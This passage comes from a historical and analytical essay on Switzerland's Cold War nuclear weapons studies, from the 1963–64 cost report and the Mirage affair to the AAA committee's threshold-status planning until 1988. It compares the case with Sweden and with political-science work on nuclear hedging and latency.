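| Preparatory work, granted June 1964 | One specialist's post | About 3 years | Not stated |
| 400 warheads, General Staff plan of 1968 | 1.5 to 2.6 billion | 15 years | 100 to 175 million |

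The low annual averages for the uranium route are misleading. The physicists expected to need up to 200 million francs a year while the plants were being built. At that rate 720 million would last less than four years, so most of the money would have to come early, before the army had a single weapon. The physicists' annual figures also left out the aircraft or missiles needed to carry the bombs. The General Staff was still asking for money to study uranium centrifuges, fast-spinning machines for enrichment, which suggests that the lower estimate depended on a technology Switzerland had not mastered. Swedish planners had consistently thought the plutonium route was cheaper.

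Annasohn took the report to the cabinet's military delegation on 28 November. He said a Swiss weapon seemed technically possible and not disproportionately expensive, though certainly outside current budget plans. A firmer answer would take another three years and about 20 million francs. He personally thought that 50 bombs of 60 to 100 kilotons, each several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, were too small an arsenal for the investment. The planners had chosen that type for the first stage because the air force's new Mirage fighters could carry it.

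Willy Spühler, the Social Democratic minister for transport and energy, called a Swiss strategic deterrent nonsense. He said it might attract nuclear strikes and that the project would keep young graduates away from industry for years. If he had to answer immediately, he would say no. But the delegation made no decision, and the full cabinet, which received a shortened report dated 5 December, only asked the General Staff for further studies. Ministers who shared Spühler's doubts did not need to vote against the weapon while studies continued.

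The planners treated the request as genuine. In April 1964 Studer signed a paper on testing bombs in caverns, at a site that troops could seal off for two or three kilometres around. On 24 April Annasohn asked for the 20 million to pay for the search for Swiss uranium, work on centrifuges, and studies of weapon technology and possible tests. Over three years, this came to a third of the uranium programme's average annual spending each year, and it should have been easy to grant if the cabinet had seriously wanted an answer.

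Schmid, who had drawn up the detailed plan, wanted the work done in the open. He told Annasohn that constantly lying about it went against his character. Annasohn agreed, and argued to Chaudet in May that preliminary studies were not a decision to acquire anything. The cabinet ignored the suggestion. Openness would have forced ministers to defend the studies in public, after two referendum campaigns in which they had insisted that no decision was imminent.

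On 5 June the cabinet took note of the report and told two ministries to assemble, over about three years, the documents it would need for a decision. It cut the funding to the salary of one new specialist in the General Staff, which had a mandate to prepare a decision on a programme costing at least 720 million francs. It also repeated that any approach abroad needed its permission. According to Cerutti, the ministers took care not to repeal the 1958 declaration.

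### The Mirage affair

On the day Annasohn asked for his 20 million, the cabinet asked parliament for a further 576 million francs to buy Mirage fighters. (Stussi-Lauterburg gives 567 million elsewhere in the same history.) In 1961 the government had put the price of 100 aircraft at 871 million. The overrun led to the modern Swiss state's first parliamentary inquiry, which reported on 1 September 1964 that the government had misled parliament. Parliament cut the order to 57 aircraft. Annasohn left at the end of the year, and the air force commander, Etienne Primault, was also forced out. Chaudet stayed until 1966, with much less authority.

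Both officers had been among the strongest supporters of the nuclear option. In 1957 Primault had told the national defence commission that with a plane like the Mirage, able to carry atomic bombs as far as Moscow, one could imagine using such bombs on enemy territory. The cabinet minutes of the Mirage purchase in December 1960 do not mention nuclear weapons, but Cerutti thinks it likely that the General Staff preferred the aircraft partly because it could carry them, and that the officers hoped for French help later. He adds that the rival aircraft, the Swedish Draken, might have led to exchanges with Sweden on nuclear matters.

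Cerutti reports that all the historians he consulted regard the affair as a kind of turning point for the nuclear project, and Stussi-Lauterburg calls it the deciding one. The additional credit for the aircraft equalled four-fifths of the whole 35-year estimate for a uranium bomb. Parliament had just learned how wrong a military estimate could be, even for a plane that a foreign company was already building, and an estimate for a Swiss bomb deserved much less trust. Under the 1958 rule on separate credits, the government would also have had to ask parliament openly for the bomb money.

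The chronology fits less well. Spühler had opposed the weapon in November 1963, before the overrun became public, and the cabinet had declined to discuss the substance of the MAP report. It refused the 20 million in June 1964, when the extra credit was already causing trouble but almost three months before the inquiry reported. The affair probably made the refusal easier, and it removed the people who might have got it reversed. But the ministers had been avoiding the question for years.

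The studies continued. In October 1965 the cabinet agreed that civil nuclear energy had clear priority. On 28 January 1966 it approved a programme that included uranium centrifuges and the physics of fast breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. The transport and energy ministry would lead, and the General Staff's technical division could take part. This resembled the Swedish arrangement of the 1940s, which kept the military option inside civil research and which Sweden was then giving up.

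### The declaration that stayed in force

The cabinet never formally withdrew its July 1958 statement, so foreign governments continued to read it as Swiss policy. The Swiss ambassador in Moscow had been the first to see the effect. According to the summary of his letter in Dodis, the edition of Swiss diplomatic documents, he tried to calm Mikoyan but expected Moscow to watch Switzerland more closely. Cerutti reports that the ambassador also noticed that, for the first time in his posting, a Soviet leader had not toasted peaceful and neutral Switzerland.

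The suspicion lasted. *Reconciling Neutrality and Reality*, an essay by the US State Department historian Tudda, mentions a Soviet complaint that Switzerland had refused to rule out nuclear weapons even after signing the test ban, and might therefore turn peaceful technology to military use. Tudda cites a conversation between the American and Soviet foreign ministers, Dean Rusk and Andrei Gromyko, on 5 December 1964. By then the Swiss General Staff had only one specialist. Moscow was worried about a stated intention with almost no programme behind it. Keeping the option open therefore served Switzerland poorly, because it caused diplomatic trouble without producing much capability.

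The evidence on Washington is thinner. Stussi-Lauterburg finds hints of American unease in the Swiss files from 1961, and says the Americans were apparently alarmed to hear about the MAP report while the physicists were still writing it. He thinks the Swiss studies probably strengthened American interest in a non-proliferation treaty, mainly because other countries might follow the Swiss example, but he cites no American document for this.

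Tudda's essay describes how the Americans handled Swiss requests for sensitive material. In the spring of 1963 two Swiss companies each asked to import 10,001 curies of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in watchmaking and to boost the explosion of nuclear weapons. Their combined requests exceeded the American limit of 20,000 curies by two. The US Atomic Energy Commission demanded the right to visit Swiss facilities and a pledge of peaceful use. The Swiss science attaché would have preferred simply to promise to stay under the limit, and the commission approved the sale only after he personally assured it that Switzerland would accept American safeguards. Tudda does not connect this caution with the 1958 declaration, and the same rules might have applied to any buyer. In July 1965 a State Department official recommended extending nuclear co-operation with Switzerland for 30 years, so American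 unease can't have been severe.

The declaration mattered more inside Switzerland. Stussi-Lauterburg points out the contradiction between the official aim of arming the army with nuclear weapons and the tiny staff that was supposed to prepare for it. Planners who wanted to do more could always cite that aim, which left ministers who wanted to do less with only the budget as an argument. Withdrawing the declaration would have removed the contradiction, but it would have required the cabinet to make the decision it had been putting off.

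### Nello Celio and the 400 warheads

Nello Celio, who took over the Military Department in January 1967, was the first minister in that post to turn against the project. He asked his officials for a history of the question and was somewhat surprised to learn from their thirteen-page reply what the cabinet had approved a year earlier. On 27 May he wrote to his colleagues that any work by his department on centrifuges and breeder reactors would plainly suggest that somebody wanted to develop atomic bombs. He wanted the department to distance itself completely.

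Celio didn't want to close the question. He thought it would be wrong to sign a non-proliferation treaty without getting something in return, and he let two or three people work on nuclear weapons full-time, though the planners had asked for a group of 15 that would grow to 52 over five years. Stussi-Lauterburg describes Celio's position as keeping freedom of action without building the bomb. This is close to what Erlander had settled on in Sweden, but Erlander had hundreds of researchers to keep the Swedish option credible.

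The officers' plans grew even as the chances of carrying them out fell. In 1968 the General Staff's operations section estimated that 400 warheads would cost 100 to 175 million francs a year, assuming enriched uranium, the cheaper material. The warheads were to be ready within 15 years, for use with the existing fighters, missile launchers and a guided missile the army did not yet have. The total would be between 1.5 and 2.6 billion francs, two to three and a half times the 1963 estimate for uranium, spent in less than half the time. Even the lower yearly figure was five times the earlier average. The two estimates do not contradict each other, because the 1968 plan would also have produced eight times as many bombs as the first stage planned in 1964. But the difference suggests that the 1963 figure of 720 million had given the cabinet little idea of the arsenal its officers wanted.

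In May 1968 Celio refused to let the planners set up a secret co-ordinating committee. The chief of the General Staff got the refusal reconsidered and received permission. On 1 July Celio moved to the finance ministry, which gave the project's opponents a minister who controlled the money. In 1969 the federal finance administration refused to include 1.5 million francs for centrifuges in the next year's budget.

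*Das Kraftwerk und die Bombe*, a brochure from the Austrian climate ministry (BMK), instead attributes the end of the Swiss plans to the January 1969 meltdown of the experimental reactor at Lucens, which the federal government had helped to fund. The accident was a severe setback for Swiss reactor development, in which the army had once placed its hopes. But the 1968 plan relied on enriched uranium and didn't need that reactor, and the cabinet had been denying the project adequate money and staff since 1964. By the time Lucens failed, the government's main open question was whether to sign the NPT. It signed that November, seven months after setting up a small committee to maintain Swiss nuclear expertise.

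## Swiss hedging inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1969–1988

On 30 April 1969, after consulting the foreign, interior and energy ministries, the Swiss Military Department created a Working Committee for Nuclear Issues (*Arbeitsausschuss für Atomfragen*, or AAA). According to Stussi-Lauterburg, the committee was meant to give Switzerland enough specialist knowledge to count as a threshold state, one that could build nuclear weapons soon after deciding to. Switzerland signed the NPT on 27 November that year.

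The government had thus prepared a way to reverse course before it signed the treaty. Switzerland did not ratify until 9 March 1977, so for a little over seven years it had the committee and no binding commitment. The committee then continued for nearly twelve years after ratification.

To illustrate what the planners feared, Stussi-Lauterburg gives the example of Germany acquiring nuclear weapons while the treaty collapsed. The cabinet would then have had to decide whether Switzerland should do the same, and the AAA was supposed to keep that option open.

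### What a member could still study

No article of the NPT, in its official Swiss text *Vertrag über die Nichtverbreitung von Kernwaffen* (1968), forbids members to calculate what a weapon would cost, study how one works or write plans for building one. The text also does not define when preparation becomes manufacture. Members could still use enrichment, the technology that interested the Swiss planners most, for peaceful purposes.

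Swiss officials also had reason to see the commitment as limited in time. In May 1969 the foreign minister, Willy Spühler, told parliamentary committees that by signing, Switzerland would give up nuclear weapons for at least 25 years. The treaty provided for a conference at that point to decide whether to extend it, and any member could leave earlier on three months' notice. Even a government that intended to comply might therefore plan for the treaty's end.

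This reading of the law was sound, but the right to withdraw on three months' notice is of little use to a country that needs years to build a weapon. In 1963 the General Staff had wanted another three years just to establish firmly whether a Swiss weapon was feasible. For threshold status to be useful, Switzerland would have needed plants and trained people as well as studies. The treaty allowed much of this under inspection, but the government did not pay for it.

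### The delay in ratifying

On 20 August 1968, the day after Sweden signed, Spühler had proposed that Switzerland sign too. He wrote that the treaty did Switzerland no serious military harm, since nuclear weapons did not seem likely to improve its defence. The next day the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, invaded Czechoslovakia, and amid the general indignation the cabinet put off signing for fifteen months. Cerutti reports that the Swiss also asked the Swedes for their view, and the Swedes thought neutral countries had a duty to join.

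Nearly five of the seven years between Switzerland's signature and ratification of the treaty passed before the cabinet asked parliament for its approval, in October 1974. Cerutti attributes the slow ratification to the treaty's opponents in parliament, above all in the Council of States, the upper house, who did delay it after that. A committee of that house took up the treaty in November 1974, the cabinet sent it a further report in January 1976, and the house approved ratification only that June. Other industrial countries were also late. West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands ratified in May 1975, and Japan in June 1976. A Swiss government worried about a German bomb had some reason to wait for West Germany to ratify, though it went to parliament before that happened.

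By 1976 the case for joining the treaty was largely commercial. The foreign minister, Pierre Graber, presented it that November to a committee of the National Council, the lower house, whose members had spent part of the afternoon discussing whether Switzerland might one day acquire nuclear weapons. In the published text of his speech, *Exposé des Vorstehers des Politischen Departements, P. Graber* (Graber, 2022), he calls this the wrong question and asks instead whether Switzerland could afford to stay out.

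The main exporters of nuclear technology had formed the London Club, which was tightening controls on sales. It treated NPT members as privileged partners, while outsiders faced stricter controls and lost access to research co-operation. Canada was already refusing Switzerland its best trading terms until it ratified the treaty, and the United States had announced that it would renegotiate all its nuclear agreements. Graber saw no supplier that could replace them within ten years. South Africa could sell uranium but had promised its European partners not to pass on material or know-how to third countries. Staying out of the treaty would also make other states suspect that Switzerland meant to become a nuclear power.

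Graber also compared inspections inside and outside the treaty. Outside it, the IAEA could check all Swiss nuclear material and installations, and follow them abroad if Switzerland exported them. Under the treaty, inspectors would follow only the flow of material, and their rights would end if Switzerland left. He presented this as an advantage for industry. If he was right, a government that wanted to keep a distant nuclear option open also had good reason to ratify, because the treaty's inspections would restrict it less and be easier to end. The National Council approved the treaty on 14 December 1976.

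### Twenty-seven meetings

The AAA met 27 times in its nearly twenty years, about once every nine months. Its budget for 1970 to 1972 was 67,949.30 francs, which included the pay of two physicists who worked for a time on its scientific advisory council. In 1964 the chief of the General Staff had asked for 20 million francs for a period of the same length, almost 300 times as much.

The country's military planners were also losing their technical base with the closure of Diorit, a heavy-water research reactor at Würenlingen that could train the specialists a plutonium programme would need. Johann Jakob Vischer, then chief of the General Staff, judged the closure harmless in military terms and wanted to concentrate on enrichment. He also had doubts about the purpose of the work, saying that the will to become a threshold power "did not seem clearly distinguishable to him, at least not on government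 level".

The upper house's vote in 1976 sobered the committee, which saw no further need for its scientific council and disbanded it. The committee continued under a slightly altered decree of 1977. Ratification thus weakened the hedge, and there is little evidence that hedging had delayed it much.

The committee's aim became more explicit after Switzerland had bound itself to the treaty. Josef Feldmann, a deputy chief of staff (not the justice minister who pressed for the 1958 declaration), wrote the paper *Swiss Politics in the Question of Nuclear Armament*, which guided the AAA from 1977 until its end. Feldmann concluded that Switzerland had an interest in taking every measure the NPT permitted to secure its status as a threshold power for the long term.

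On 28 September 1979 Hans Senn, Vischer's successor, ordered the AAA to prepare, and periodically update, a technical study of how Switzerland could reach threshold status. If political or technological changes completely altered the situation, the committee was to propose measures in good time. Feldmann had written of securing and maintaining threshold status, not of reaching it. The difference may come partly from the translation of the official history, but Senn's wording is more accurate, because Switzerland had no enrichment plant, no reprocessing plant and, as far as the AAA knew, no uranium of its own.

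Most of the committee's effort went to other projects. Without the scientific council, other departments could more easily bring in work that was unrelated to the committee's original task but needed its approval, such as protecting equipment against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. These projects competed with the threshold studies for the same small budget. The Military Department's procurement chief and his staff, who understood better than anyone how hard it would be to acquire a weapon, eventually steered the discussion away from trigger mechanisms and other questions of weapon design. Their posts had been created because of the Mirage affair, so the scandal that had damaged the nuclear project in 1964 was still hindering it more than a decade later.

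### The uranium at Wimmis

The AAA discussed several times how Switzerland might buy natural uranium and store it as a precaution. None of its members pointed out that the state already had five and a half tonnes in a powder factory at Wimmis, in the Bernese Oberland, left over from the Belgian purchase of the 1950s. A member of parliament, Alfred Schaller, had described the stock in a popular illustrated magazine in September 1958, and the General Staff's head of planning still knew of it in October 1963.

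On 12 August 1981 the cabinet decided to end the secrecy around the uranium, put it under international control as the NPT provides, and transfer responsibility for it to the energy ministry. Switzerland's safeguards agreement with the IAEA dates from September 1978, so the material seems to have stayed outside inspection for almost three more years. The ministers still thought it necessary to consult the AAA, but they gave away the army's only nuclear material, and Stussi-Lauterburg takes this as a sign that they regarded a Swiss bomb as a thing of the past.

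The loss had little military importance. Swedish estimates of the uranium needed to start up weapons reactors began at 10 tonnes in 1953 and soon passed 100. The episode matters more as evidence about the committee, whose main task was to preserve knowledge but which had lost track of the one material asset it could have used.

### A German request

In 1985 the West German military attaché asked for copies of some of the AAA's studies, whose authors and titles he knew. The committee's technical secretary was not surprised and asked for permission to give him part of the material in exchange for something of equal value. It is unclear from the files whether the attaché received anything.

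Stussi-Lauterburg infers that other countries were also preparing, at least on paper, for the breakdown of the NPT. That is plausible, but an attaché's job is to find out what a neighbour's army is doing, so he would have had reason to ask even if his own government had no such plans. Stussi-Lauterburg also infers, on stronger grounds, that by 1985 the people concerned had forgotten the cabinet's 1960 ruling that nobody could approach foreign governments about nuclear weapons without its express decision.

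He is also sure that swapping studies would not have broken the treaty, but that depends on what was in them. As non-nuclear members, West Germany and Switzerland had both promised not to seek or accept help in making nuclear weapons. A paper on the general path to threshold status probably would not have broken that promise, but one on trigger mechanisms might have.

The request also shows how one country's hedging can encourage another's. The Swiss committee existed largely because of what Germany might do, and now a German officer wanted to read its work. If officials in Bonn had concluded that the Swiss expected the treaty to fail, they would have had a little more reason to prepare for that themselves. There is no evidence that they reached that conclusion, and the AAA's budget was so small that the effect would have been slight. A better-funded hedge would presumably have worried Switzerland's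 neighbours more.

### No minister to confirm the aim

By the early 1980s the committee's members were questioning whether a Swiss nuclear weapon made sense. New assignments, such as a study of makeshift bombs, did not settle their doubts. Their doubts grew as relations between Washington and Moscow improved after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985.

On 31 December 1985 the AAA's chairman, Gérard de Loes, wrote to Jean-Pascal Delamuraz, head of the Military Department. He wanted Delamuraz to get the cabinet to state officially that Switzerland still wished to be a threshold state. Delamuraz was reserved. In 1986 a disappointed de Loes spoke openly of dissolving the committee because, he said, it had no mandate. Strictly, it had one in the 1977 decree and Senn's order. Stussi-Lauterburg suspects that de Loes had stopped believing in the mandate and wanted the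 cabinet to restore his confidence. The department's procurement group nevertheless carried out another study, in which it stressed how explosive the question was and doubted that the work was appropriate.

In 1987 Paul Rechsteiner, a member of the National Council, asked the government twice within a week whether the group still existed and, if so, why. The cabinet replied that the group still existed and that ministers had not decided whether to extend its term beyond 1988. They then avoided defending the studies by letting the term run out, much as ministers in the 1960s had avoided voting on the weapon by asking for more studies.

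The AAA then voted to request its own dissolution, with one abstention and no votes against. Eugen Lüthy, chief of the General Staff, supported the request. Arnold Koller, who by then headed the Military Department, closed the matter on 1 November 1988, and the committee ceased to exist at the end of the year.

Switzerland has since accepted wider inspections under an additional protocol that came into force in 2005, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. It has not joined the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, and on 1 April 2026 the government recommended that voters reject a popular initiative to join it (Swiss Federal Council, *Nuclear Weapons Ban Initiative*, 2026).

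### Did it end in 1969 or in 1988?

Cerutti regards Switzerland's signing of the treaty in 1969 as the definitive break for the military project. The Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb*, a short popular account, says the secret programme continued until it was officially closed in 1988, though it also calls the Swiss bomb a "paper tiger". The evidence for the later date comes from Stussi-Lauterburg's official history, which reports that officers put the aim of threshold status in writing after ratification and that the chairman was still trying to revive it in 1985.

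The evidence is uneven. Stussi-Lauterburg wrote the official history from internal files that the chief of the General Staff had assembled on the president's orders. Cerutti noted in 2012 that researchers still could not see all the papers from after 1969, so he qualified his verdict, and he relied on the official history for the AAA. That history is weaker as a source because the army chose the files and a federal employee wrote it, but an official author had little reason to invent a committee that pursued threshold status inside the NPT.

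The two historians disagree more about what was ending than about events. Cerutti is right that no weapons project survived 1969. Nobody in the AAA ordered equipment, tested a component or had the money to do so. But hedging survived as an aim that the army held and the cabinet tolerated. Even Stussi-Lauterburg writes that signing the treaty closed a gap in policy that had been narrowing since the Mirage affair.

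### What the committee kept

The AAA's mandate rested on a decree and a standing order that remained in force under several chiefs of the General Staff. Either could have justified a larger effort if Europe had become more dangerous. The work probably lasted so long because stopping it required a formal decision and continuing it did not.

It kept enough knowledge for a foreign attaché to want to read it, but was less successful at keeping people. Two physicists had worked for it for a while, and it had no scientific council after 1976. Many of Sweden's former weapons researchers had moved into disarmament work, but Switzerland had never had a comparable group.

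The committee also failed to shorten the country's breakout time. Any latent capability Switzerland gained in these years came from its civil nuclear industry, which, as Graber had pointed out, depended on foreign uranium and equipment. Suppliers could have cut off both as soon as Switzerland gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

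## What comparative research says about hedging and renunciation

By the early 1970s little remained of Sweden's weapons programme that could be restarted, while a Swiss committee went on studying threshold status for nearly twelve years after Switzerland ratified the NPT. Two countries are too few to show which outcome is typical. Since 2002 political scientists have compared many more, using case studies and lists of nuclear plants. Most of them studied why states seek the bomb, or whether coming close to having one makes a state safer. Hardly anyone has tested whether waiting makes a weapon easier to give up, so any answer has to come from studies with other aims.

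### Levite gives the strategy a name

*Never Say Never Again*, Ariel Levite's article from the winter of 2002–03, brought the term "nuclear hedging" into this research. Levite wrote it while he was a visiting fellow at Stanford University and about to take a senior post at Israel's atomic energy commission. The article begins with the forecast by experts in the 1960s that there would be dozens of nuclear-armed states. Forty years later there were fewer than ten.

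Levite found that a surprisingly large number of states had started towards a nuclear weapon and then turned back, which he called nuclear reversal. He argued that many of them had turned back only partway and were hedging. He defined hedging as a national strategy of maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly, within several weeks to a few years, using the state's own technical capacity.

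On a strict reading of Levite's time limit, neither Sweden nor Switzerland hedged, although officers in both countries wanted to. In 1965 Sweden's FOA still expected to need five and a half years, and in 1968 the Swiss General Staff planned for warheads within fifteen years. Sweden would qualify under Jonter's estimate of two years or less. Switzerland could qualify under Levite's phrase about appearances, because of its declaration of July 1958.

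Levite reviewed the known cases and earlier studies but did not run a statistical test. He attributed restraint mainly to the United States, which had created a political climate that encouraged other states to forgo weapons or hold back their programmes. He also warned that some of these states might resume them. On his account, a reversal can be a hedge, and an outsider may be unable to tell for decades whether a state has given up weapons or is hedging.

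### Counting the states that could build a bomb

Estimating how often hedging ends in renunciation requires a list of states that could have built a bomb. The early lists were poor. Sagan (2010) collected examples of loose counting, including a 2005 Greenpeace claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons "in several months". Other estimates ran as high as 69, a figure that seems to include any state with a civil nuclear programme. One index, adapted from the industrial indicators Meyer used in the 1980s, gave the highest possible score for 2001 to Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela, none of which could make fissile material.

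*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts the enrichment and reprocessing plants built between 1939 and 2012 in the 69 countries that had ever built a research reactor. Fuhrmann and Tkach searched trade journals, official records and other published sources. They required at least two independent sources to record a plant, and at least five to conclude that a country had never tried to build one. They found 241 plants in 31 countries. A later version of the data, distributed as *nl_1.2_df*, lists 253 plants.

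Only ten of the 31 countries built nuclear weapons. (*Atomic Ambiguity*, a later study discussed below, gives thirteen states once or currently armed, probably because it adds the three that inherited Soviet weapons.) Twenty-two of the 31 built plants at least partly for military purposes, so about a dozen did so without ever getting an arsenal. This is the best numerical support for the idea that states often come close to a bomb without getting one. But the dozen includes Iraq, which lost its programme through bombing, war and inspections, and the dataset does not separate states that chose to stop from those that were forced to.

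Fuhrmann and Tkach's nuclear latency dataset contains little information about Sweden and Switzerland. It counts a state as latent if it has at least one working enrichment or reprocessing plant, even a laboratory. Switzerland never had one. Sweden could qualify only through laboratories that separated tiny amounts of plutonium, because it never built a larger reprocessing plant. The Netherlands qualifies because it enriches uranium on a large scale, though it has shown no serious interest in weapons. The dataset records what states can do but not what their governments want.

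### Whether latent capability protects a state

A state has more reason to keep a latent nuclear capability if it protects the state. Fuhrmann and Tkach tested whether it does by estimating the chance that one state would start a militarised dispute with another in each year from 1945 to 2000. Such disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. They found that a target with latent capability was nearly 40 per cent less likely to face one. They argue that rivals have reason to be careful because an attack might push the target into building a bomb.

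They also found that latent states were 77 per cent more likely to start disputes, but this result was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for states with active weapons programmes. They called their findings far from definitive.

Mehta and Whitlark came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017). They found no significant relationship between latent capability and being targeted in violent disputes. Latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes. They write in the abstract that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". The two results might both be true if latent capability discouraged threats and troop movements but not fighting. Even then, the protective effect would be a weak reason for a government to keep an enrichment plant, because it depends on how a researcher defines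 a dispute.

Washington does not always respond with pressure. Using data on diplomatic events, Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) found in *Atomic Ambiguity* that the United States made more friendly overtures to states with openly declared, laboratory-scale plants. They argue that such plants leave the owner's intentions unclear, which gives Washington a reason to court some of these states before they go further. The United States made a roughly similar overture to Sweden when it offered reactor fuel and information under Atoms for Peace. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) acknowledged that although latent capability is more common than nuclear weapons, "very little is actually known about it".

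### Narang's three kinds of hedger

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, returned the focus to the government's intentions. Narang (2016), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguished hedging from three active strategies for getting the bomb. A sprinter builds openly and as fast as it can, a hider builds in secret, and a sheltered state builds while a great power protects it. Narang (2022), in *Seeking the Bomb*, developed the scheme at length. A hedger is undecided about whether it wants nuclear weapons, and it prepares for a possible later programme while deliberately holding back from building.

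Narang divides hedgers according to why they wait and how far they go:

| Type | Attitude to the weapon | Fissile material | Work on the weapon | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Not now, with interest only at the fringes | Below weapons grade | None | Argentina, Brazil |
| Insurance | Not now, but later if a certain condition arises | Below weapons grade, perhaps work towards more | Possibly some theory | Japan, West Germany |
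| Hard | Not now, but openly not never | Able to make weapons grade | Theory, no physical work | Sweden, Switzerland, India before it chose to build |

In his account, the choice depends first on whether a state faces an acute security threat. Without one, it will at most hedge technically. A threatened state with a nuclear-armed ally will hedge against losing that ally. A threatened state without such an ally will hedge hard for as long as its politicians disagree about the weapon. Only a state with both the threat and a domestic consensus goes on to build. Its choice among the active strategies then depends on whether others can stop it and whether a great power will protect it.

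Dizikes (2022), in *A look at how countries go nuclear, and why some do not*, reports Narang's count of at least 29 countries that have made efforts towards nuclear weapons. Of these, 19 tried to build one and ten succeeded, which leaves about ten that never went beyond hedging. Because states change course, Narang codes 46 strategies in all, and he says his theory correctly predicts 40 of them.

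That is a good score, but it measures how well the theory predicts a state's strategy, not how well it predicts renunciation. Narang treats hedging as a stage at which a state can pause indefinitely, go on to build weapons, as India did, or reverse course, as Sweden did. In his account, waiting does not itself favour either building or renouncing, and the outcome depends on which side wins the domestic argument. He therefore advises outsiders to keep a hedger's politicians divided, for example through progress on disarmament. Undén did something similar inside Sweden when he tied the Swedish decision to the test-ban talks.

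The theory would be circular, and so impossible to disprove, if the main evidence that a country lacked a consensus were that it never decided to build. Narang partly avoids this by citing party positions and American intelligence reports from the time. He says that three of Sweden's four main parties supported funding for nuclear weapons research in 1955. But parties could support research without supporting a weapon, and Erlander used that ambiguity.

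### How the studies classify Sweden and Switzerland

Narang classifies Sweden as a hard hedger from 1945 to 1966. By his own indicators, a hard hedger should be able to produce weapons-grade material, which Sweden never could. He says that not every indicator has to be present. But he also quotes Paul Cole, an American analyst, who wrote in 1996 that by the late 1950s Sweden lacked only a clear political commitment to production. According to Jonter's archival work, it also lacked a reactor for weapons plutonium and a reprocessing plant. If Jonter is right, a decision in 1958 to build the bomb would have started a long construction programme, which later governments could have slowed or cancelled.

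Switzerland fits the category even less well. It faced a threat, had officers who wanted the bomb and held two national votes on the subject, but in 1964 the cabinet gave the General Staff only one extra specialist. Narang's grouping rests on the two countries' shared neutrality and divided politics. He writes that Sweden faced the Soviet Union alone, whereas Debs and Monteiro's *Nuclear Politics* (2016) discusses Sweden in a chapter on "loose allies". Swedish officers privately expected Western help, so both descriptions have some support, but a statistical study can use only one.

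The dates also differ. In *The Key to Nuclear Restraint*, Jonter (2016) dates Sweden's development of a latent capability to 1945–1959 and its abandonment of the weapon plans to 1961–1975. Jonter's plan for a comparison of Sweden and Switzerland, published in the conference volume *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2013), covers the years from 1945 to Switzerland's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1977.

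| Source | What the dates describe | Sweden | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narang | Hard hedging | 1945–66 | 1950s and early 1960s |
| Jonter (2016) | Abandonment of the plans | 1961–75 | Not covered |
| Jonter and Rosengren | Signature and ratification of the NPT | 1968–70 | 1969–77 |
| Cerutti | End of the military project | Not covered | 1969 |
| Stussi-Lauterburg | End of the AAA | Not covered | 1988 |

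Narang dates the start of the Swedish hedge to the first research, ten years before FOA considered a weapon technically possible. If hedging requires some ability to build, the hedge began in 1955 at the earliest and lasted about eleven years instead of twenty-one. He dates its end to the government's refusal to fund FOA's next stage. Parliament's decision came two years later, and Cole believed that some research continued in secret even after that. Narang also dates Sweden's ratification of the NPT to 1972, but it took place in January 1970.

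The end date chosen for the Swiss hedge affects the argument more. If the hedge ended in 1969, both countries waited for about two decades and stopped when they joined the treaty, and postponement looks like a route to renunciation. If it ended in 1988, it lasted 43 years, including nearly twelve after Switzerland had bound itself not to build. One of the only two cases would then show a government renouncing a weapon in law while its army continued to hedge.

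Narang's rules do not settle when the Swiss case ended. He says that a state which explicitly forswears nuclear weapons no longer has a strategy for getting them, which would end the case in 1969 or 1977. But he also counts Japan and Germany as hedgers, and both are members of the NPT, so joining the treaty cannot by itself end a hedge. In its last decade the Swiss committee looked most like an insurance hedger, since it was preparing for a German bomb or the collapse of the treaty, although Switzerland had no ally that could abandon it. The committee hardly fits Levite's definition of hedging, because it could not have produced a weapon within a few years.

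A researcher who automatically ends every hedge at ratification will never find one that continued afterwards, however many there were.

### Latent capability as something to trade

Tristan Volpe's *Atomic Leverage* (2017) argues that a state may be able to extract concessions from Washington by promising not to build nuclear weapons if it has neither too little latent capability nor too much. A state many years from a bomb cannot convincingly threaten to build one, while a state that is almost there can threaten easily, but its promise to stop is harder to believe. His *Leveraging Latency* (2023) extends the argument to seven decades of attempts, in which some states won concessions from the superpowers this way and many others failed.

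If Volpe is right, hedging can prepare the way for renunciation by giving a government a capability it can trade for concessions. The theory also suggests when to bargain, since a state that keeps improving its capability eventually can't reassure anyone that it will stop short of a weapon. Sweden was always some years from having plutonium, so its capability was probably below the best level for bargaining throughout.

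Fuhrmann has since developed the protective side of the argument in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, which describes how a state without a bomb might deter an attacker. It can threaten to arm in response, threaten to build weapons during a long war and use them later, or leave the attacker unsure what it already has. In March 1977 the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč said that his country would arm if anyone attacked it, and that whether it had to do so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Fuhrmann lists Argentina, Taiwan and several other states that have tried something similar. He thinks latent capability can improve a state's security but that the obstacles are considerable.

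Fuhrmann points out that deterrence also requires an opponent to believe it will escape punishment if it keeps the peace. A hedger therefore has to convince others that it will build weapons if they attack and refrain if they don't. The promise to refrain resembles renunciation, but it is conditional, and it gives the state a reason to keep its capability as a deterrent for as long as it feels threatened, whereas the state Volpe describes eventually trades its option away.

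A commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity and that an American ban on Russian enriched uranium takes full effect in 2028. Some countries are therefore considering their own enrichment plants to guard against a fuel shortage. The commentary calls this a hedge against losing a supplier, and argues that the ability to enrich does not necessarily lead to weapons. Such plants would still add states to a list of latent states like Fuhrmann and Tkach's. If enough countries build them, the share of latent states that never acquire a bomb will rise even if no more states renounce weapons.

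### How waiting might make renunciation easier

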